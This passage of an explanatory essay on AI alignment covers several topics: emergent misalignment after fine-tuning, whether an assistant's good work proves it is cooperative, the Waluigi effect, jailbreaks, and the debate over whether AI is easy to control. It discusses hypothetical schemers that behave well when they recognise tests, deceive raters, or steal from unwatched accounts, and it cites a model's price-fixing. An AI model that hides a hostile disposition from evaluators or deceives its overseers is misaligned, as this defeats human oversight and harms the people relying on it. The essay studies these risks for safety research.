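Within a family, larger models usually imitate people and stay in character better, though there are exceptions, particularly when the character is less able than the model. It is less clear whether the gap between their portrayals of heroes and villains closes with size. To test this, researchers would have to score heroes and villains separately for several sizes of one family. Yi and colleagues scored them separately but did not test a range of sizes.

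*SimBench* hints that greater size and ability don't remove the weakness. Even its five best models did very badly at predicting people's answers to a questionnaire on Machiavellianism and to questions about conspiracy theories, often worse than if they had assumed an equal split among the possible answers. But they also did very badly at predicting how funny people would find a joke, so hostility can't be the whole explanation.

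The study by Jun and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because its five models included Qwen3 with 8 billion and with 235 billion parameters. In scenes with at least two immoral characters, the smaller model scored about 19 and the larger one about 30. The larger model scored about 8.4 points lower on these scenes than on the others. This gap ranged from 5.9 to 9.2 points across the five models, so the smaller Qwen3's gap was at most 0.8 points wider. If these scores are comparable, the larger model, almost thirty times the size, seems to have played villains much better but narrowed the gap only slightly, if at all.

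Two model sizes from one family can't establish a trend, and the scores measure fidelity to the character rather than competence. Post-training could also be hiding an effect of size. A larger predictor might play villains almost as well as heroes until assistant training reopens the gap. Checking this would require testing predictors of several sizes before and after identical post-training.

### Size and turning hostile

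Larger models may also be more likely to turn hostile after training on bad conduct. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They also trained a copy of each on secure code and compared the two copies' alignment on a ten-point scale. The difference, a measure of emergent misalignment, had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

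The models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of the trend in the code experiment. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. The pattern was similar within families. Llama 3.1 became misaligned in one of its two runs at 70 billion parameters and in neither at 8 billion. However, Dickson and colleagues (2025), whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found slightly less misalignment in larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters, though this could be chance. The medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, including the small ones.

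A larger model might be better at working out what sort of person writes insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and so more likely to adopt the rest of that person's character. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test this explanation, and size isn't the only thing that matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the same size as the predictor it came from, but the average effect was 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.8 for the predictor. In general, models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment.

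These scores measure how inclined a model is to act hostile, not how well it does so. The completion about tracking someone down with a gun came from DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the study, so a large model's hostile character can still be crude.

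## What a capable, helpful assistant shows about safety

Suppose an accountancy firm has used an AI assistant for a year. The assistant has prepared thousands of tax returns, explained its work clearly and made few mistakes. The partners might draw any of three conclusions from this record:

1. An AI agent can be both competent and cooperative.
2. This assistant is disposed to cooperate.
3. This assistant could do little harm if it stopped cooperating.

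One example of a competent, cooperative agent is enough to show that such agents are possible, even if the same network could play an equally capable embezzler. Suppose the partners at an accounting firm found out that their assistant had been a schemer from the start, doing good work to win their trust. A cooperative agent would still be possible, because strong symmetry runs in both directions, and a network that can play a schemer who prepares good tax returns can also play a sincere accountant who prepares them just as well. But the partners can't tell whether they have such an agent just from knowing that one is possible.

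Symmetric transfer mainly undermines the belief that the assistant could do little harm. If hostile characters have the helper's skills, every difficult tax return the assistant gets right is evidence that it could also falsify one. As its record improves, the partners can rely less on incompetence to limit the harm it could do.

### Why good work doesn't reveal a disposition

Whether the assistant is disposed to cooperate is a question about propensity. Compare two kinds of system. A steady system cooperates in every situation. A switchable one can change to a hostile character in some circumstances, for instance when it finds a bank account that nobody is watching. Suppose both do good work on 90% of ordinary tasks. By Bayes' rule,

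P(steady | good work) / P(switchable | good work) = (0.9 / 0.9) · P(steady) / P(switchable)

If the partners first put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a steady system, they should still put them at 4 to 1 even after ten thousand good returns.

If a schemer posing as a helper could do good work only 60% of the time, nine good returns out of ten would be 9.6 times as likely from a steady system, and the odds in favor of a steady system would rise from 4:1 to about 38:1. Under strong symmetry, the returns don't provide this evidence, because the schemer can prepare them as well as anyone.

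Even if a model could not scheme as capably as it helps, its good work would still be incomplete evidence that it is safe. The model may be a sincere helper until something changes its character. In *Conditional misalignment*, for example, a GPT-4o model behaved well on the standard questions until researchers added a prompt about coding. If such a model prepares tax returns as a sincere helper, their quality is no evidence about the hostile character it could switch to, even if that character would do the work badly.

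A long record without incidents makes frequent switches to hostile behavior unlikely, provided that the firm would notice them. A system that turned hostile in one task in a hundred would almost certainly cause an incident within 1,000 tasks. One that did so in one task in ten thousand would have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without an incident, and the firm would need about 30,000 clean tasks to bring that chance down to 5%. Even a record that long covers only the sort of work the firm gave the assistant.

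### Evidence that would tell them apart

Tests are more informative when the two systems would behave differently. Suppose researchers design a test in which betrayal would benefit the system, and a switchable system betrays in 5% of runs while a steady one never does. The switchable system has only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 runs without a betrayal (0.95¹⁰⁰), so that result multiplies the odds in favour of a steady system by about 169, raising the partners' odds from 4 to 1 to 676 to 1.

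But if the switchable system recognises 99% of these runs as tests and behaves well in them, its chance of passing all 100 rises to 95%. The odds then move only from 4:1 to 4.2:1. A test of disposition therefore provides little evidence if the system can tell it is being tested.

Sam Marks, later the lead author of *The Persona Selection Model*, raised this problem in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He doubted that anyone understood neural networks well enough to rule out a model that behaves well while developers are training or testing it and pursues other goals after release. He also gave an example that requires no deceit at first. Suppose that during training, users press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy. A model that cares about users' happiness and a model that cares about the button will behave identically. Further training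 of the same kind can't separate them, but they might behave differently if they could press the button themselves.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature was more active in models that had turned hostile, and a developer could check for it while the assistant works on an ordinary tax return. An honest assistant might activate the same feature when it reads a fraudster's email, so activity that the task doesn't explain would be more worrying. The partners should also start with worse odds than 4 to 1 if a developer has trained the system on insecure code.

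### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) makes the bolder argument that training a model to be friendly makes it easier to bring out an unfriendly character. The name comes from Waluigi, Luigi's roguish counterpart in Nintendo's games.

In Nardo's example prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob secretly loves croissants but hides it because he lives under a tyranny. A predictor that has learned from many novels should also keep open both the possibility that Bob is sincere and the possibility that he is pretending. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the pretender a waluigi.

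The same thing happens outside fiction. A forum that bans all discussion of pink elephants probably has members who keep bringing them up, so a model can learn to expect violations wherever it sees a rule. Nardo also argues that most of the information needed to describe a character specifies which traits matter, such as politeness or honesty, and very little specifies whether the character has each trait or its opposite. Once training has specified a polite, honest assistant, a few more words are enough to get a rude, dishonest one.

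Nardo argued that a single rude reply rules out a luigi, who would never be rude, but a polite reply doesn't rule out a waluigi, who is pretending to be a luigi. Nardo inferred that a chatbot will eventually turn into a waluigi and stay one. Training on people's ratings wouldn't prevent this, since a good pretender gives the answers that people rate highly. Nardo's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes became hostile to its users in early 2023 and, in the examples Nardo had seen, never became friendly again.

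Commenters soon found a mistake in the claim about where conversations end up. Suppose a luigi always says A, a waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the two characters are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so ten in a row raise them to 1,024 to 1. The probability of ever seeing a B is 50%, because half the time the character is a luigi.

Other commenters replied that a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account. If it could use only the last ten replies, the odds could never go above 1,024 to 1, and every new reply would have at least about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. A B would eventually come, and if an exposed waluigi keeps saying B, the luigi would never return. But the chance of a B depends heavily on this limit, and with 100 replies it would fall below one in 10³⁰. Nardo accepted that the original argument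 was sloppy and that the change wasn't inevitable. A model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever.

The waluigi in this example is a poor pretender who gives himself away half the time. Nardo thought training would have removed characters like him and left those who deceive from the start, each waiting for a particular phrase. A perfect pretender says A as reliably as a luigi, so friendly replies leave the odds unchanged, as the good tax returns did. Nardo is right that friendliness can't rule out a hidden deceiver, but this gives no reason to think one was likely in the first place.

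The claim that training on ratings makes matters worse is weaker. One commenter pointed out that a waluigi gets a low rating whenever it slips, so training makes it less likely in proportion to how often it slips. Another asked why waluigis are a particular worry, since a character who behaves well and later rants about toaster ovens would earn the same ratings. If a character never slips during training, the ratings give it no advantage over a sincere helper.

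Experience with chatbots also went against the prediction. A commenter used one of Nardo's prompts, in which rebels free a prisoner from OpenAI's tyranny, to get ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car, but ChatGPT refused the next forbidden request. Luz de Araujo and colleagues later found the same drift back towards the Assistant in long conversations.

Nardo's answer to such cases was that the character who refuses may be a waluigi who has gone back to pretending. That is possible, but then neither friendly nor hostile replies could count against the theory. Its defenders would need another kind of evidence, such as a difference inside the network between sincere and pretended refusals.

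### How much harm a hostile character could do

The partners can't be sure that the assistant is steady, so they also need to know what it could do if it weren't. A simple estimate is

expected harm = p · k · r

where p is the probability that a hostile character acts, k is its competence, and r is what it can reach. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the assistant tries to steal from the firm's clients, it would get away with 20% of the money within its reach, and £5 million is within reach. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. If a new version of the assistant is twice as skilled, and its hostile character improves in proportion, it would get away with 40%, and the expected loss would be £20,000.

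This can happen even if the hostile character is less skilled than the helper. In the following table, the helper's skill starts at 10 and doubles twice, while the hostile character's starts at 8 (the units are arbitrary).

| Helper's skill | Hostile skill if it stays at 80% of the helper's | Hostile skill if it stays 2 points behind | Hostile skill if it never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
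| 20 | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| 40 | 32 | 38 | 8 |

Harm stays level only in the last column, where the gap between the helper's skill and the hostile character's grows from 2 points to 32. A constant gap, in points or as a percentage, only delays the harm. For example, if the helper's skill doubled every year, a hostile character with 80% of that skill would be about four months behind.

Comparisons between models of different sizes show little sign that the gap between playing a helper and playing a schemer widens as models get larger. However, they measured how faithfully models played the roles, and the gap in competence might change differently with size. When models took both sides of the same persuasion task, the gap was often small.

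Harm can also rise faster than skill. If a fraud has 20 steps and the schemer gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole fraud succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12%. A modest improvement in skill may therefore make a clumsy, seemingly harmless schemer dangerous.

The firm can do more about r than about k, since it wants a skilled assistant. It could let the assistant prepare payments but require a partner to approve them. The assistant could then steal only by deceiving the partner, which is harder than making a transfer.

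Multiplying the three factors is reliable only if they are independent. A patient schemer would wait until a lot of money was within reach, so an estimate of p based on a year of good conduct by an assistant that could only draft letters would be too low. Risks are also linked across firms that use the same model. With 1,000 similar firms, the total expected loss is 1,000 times as large, and a single trigger, such as a new tax form, could turn every copy hostile in the same week.

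### The case for optimism

Symmetry also supports a reassuring conclusion, that playing a villain well is no sign of being one. If steady and switchable systems can both write a convincing swindler 90% of the time, seeing a system write one doesn't change the odds that it is switchable. GPT-4o was persuasive when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories, but this isn't evidence that it would promote them unasked. Such experiments help to estimate k, and treating them as evidence about p is the same mistake the partners make when they trust the assistant because of its tax returns.

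Other reasons for optimism concern p directly. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. According to Byrnes's reply, they think developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can read and adjust every number in the network, choose everything it sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment as often as they like. The partners in the example had only a record of ordinary work, whereas a developer can put the same assistant in thousands of tempting situations.

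Pope and Belrose also argue that training would remove a secret plan to kill people. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the network during training, favours whatever improves performance. The parts of the network that maintain the plan could be used to improve performance instead, so training should gradually repurpose them. If this is right, then even before testing a model, we should think it probably has no such plan.

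The argument is strongest against a schemer who thinks about his plot while preparing every tax return, because this wastes effort. One who thinks about it only when he finds an unguarded account wastes very little. On the symmetric view, he also plans with the same parts of the network as the helper, so training can't put those parts to better use. Training would have only his goal to remove, which may take only a few words to describe.

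Marks agreed with much of the essay, including the advantages of being able to inspect a network and control its rewards. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than people, but more worried about systems far smarter than any person, released into a world where much of what they do is hard to monitor. If people reward answers that look good to them, a model could learn to deceive them. It will learn this only once it is clever enough to succeed, so the problem might appear suddenly as models improve.

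People can read a network's numbers without understanding them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that access to the numbers is a reason for hope but finds research on interpreting them too slow to justify much confidence. Byrnes thinks it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" instead of "banana". Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought researchers might have good methods for such questions in less than ten years.

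The two sides also disagree about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. Pope and Belrose regard them as a way of controlling an AI, because they get the model to do what the user wants. Marks replied that the developer wanted a model that would never say certain things, and that a little pressure was enough to make it say them. Both descriptions are accurate. A jailbroken model may have no hostile aims of its own, but for the people it harms, p includes the chance that someone else will give it hostile aims.

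In the longer term, Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Byrnes's post that this works if each generation can ensure the next is well aligned. But developers might only manage to get useful work out of a system while monitoring it closely enough to prevent a catastrophe. This approach could then fail once the work became too hard for people to check. Greenblatt still thought that AIs of about human ability could speed up safety research considerably. The formula for expected harm leaves out this benefit of skilled helpers.

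### Decent because people are

Byrnes mainly objected that *AI is easy to control* drew on the properties of language models without mentioning that other kinds of AI might not share them. Belrose denied that the arguments depended on language models. She thought they would hold for almost any system whose developers adjust its network directly.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) explains why he thinks the kind of system matters so much. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two explanations in practice. The AI can imitate, by predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it, or it can be a consequentialist, which here means that it aims for certain outcomes and searches for actions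 that will bring them about.

Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless, so the models aren't either. An AI system that searches for whatever works has no such source of decency. If its designers tell it that lying is bad, it will tend to learn that getting caught lying is bad. If they tell it to make people happy, it may consider drugging them.

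On this account, an assistant's good conduct is real, but it is evidence only about systems that get their abilities the same way. Byrnes expects superintelligence to be a different kind of system, because he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people have already written. He thinks that either another kind of AI will overtake language models, or developers will find a way to make language models consequentialists. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in either case, unless someone first discovers how to prevent it.

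Even Byrnes's argument allows for a competent, cooperative agent. He thinks people are consequentialists too, and that evolution kept most of them from being ruthless by giving them social instincts. He worries that nobody knows how to build the equivalent into a machine.

Commenters questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are so separate. One pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language models' training, so Byrnes should be less sure that their abilities come mostly from imitation. If he has underestimated the role of reinforcement learning, today's models are a better test of his theory than he allows, and they have stayed fairly decent while learning to pursue outcomes. But some of their conduct fits his prediction, such as Claude Opus 4.6's price-fixing in its simulated business.

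The same commenter asked why a model couldn't imitate the way people invent things, including the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has invented yet. He also didn't think that leaving notes for later copies of the model would be enough. He imagined a series of people who have never heard of linear algebra, each given one hour to work on inventing it before passing their notes to the next. He thought they would fail because it takes longer than an hour to absorb the ideas already in the notes.

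Byrnes thinks that an AI that makes discoveries for centuries without human help would have to keep changing its network, and would need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this standard amounts to a goal, and that training towards it would gradually outweigh what the AI had learned from people. If each round of new training were as large as the original pretraining, pretraining would make up only a tenth of the total after nine rounds.

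One commenter replied that developers could include character training in every round. If it made up 5% of each round, its share of all training would approach 5% rather than zero. The commenter also thought that an AI with good values might interpret new experiences through those values and so reinforce them, as people often do. Byrnes's calculation doesn't show whether 5% would be enough, because a small amount of training can have a large effect on character. For example, training on a little secure code removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment.
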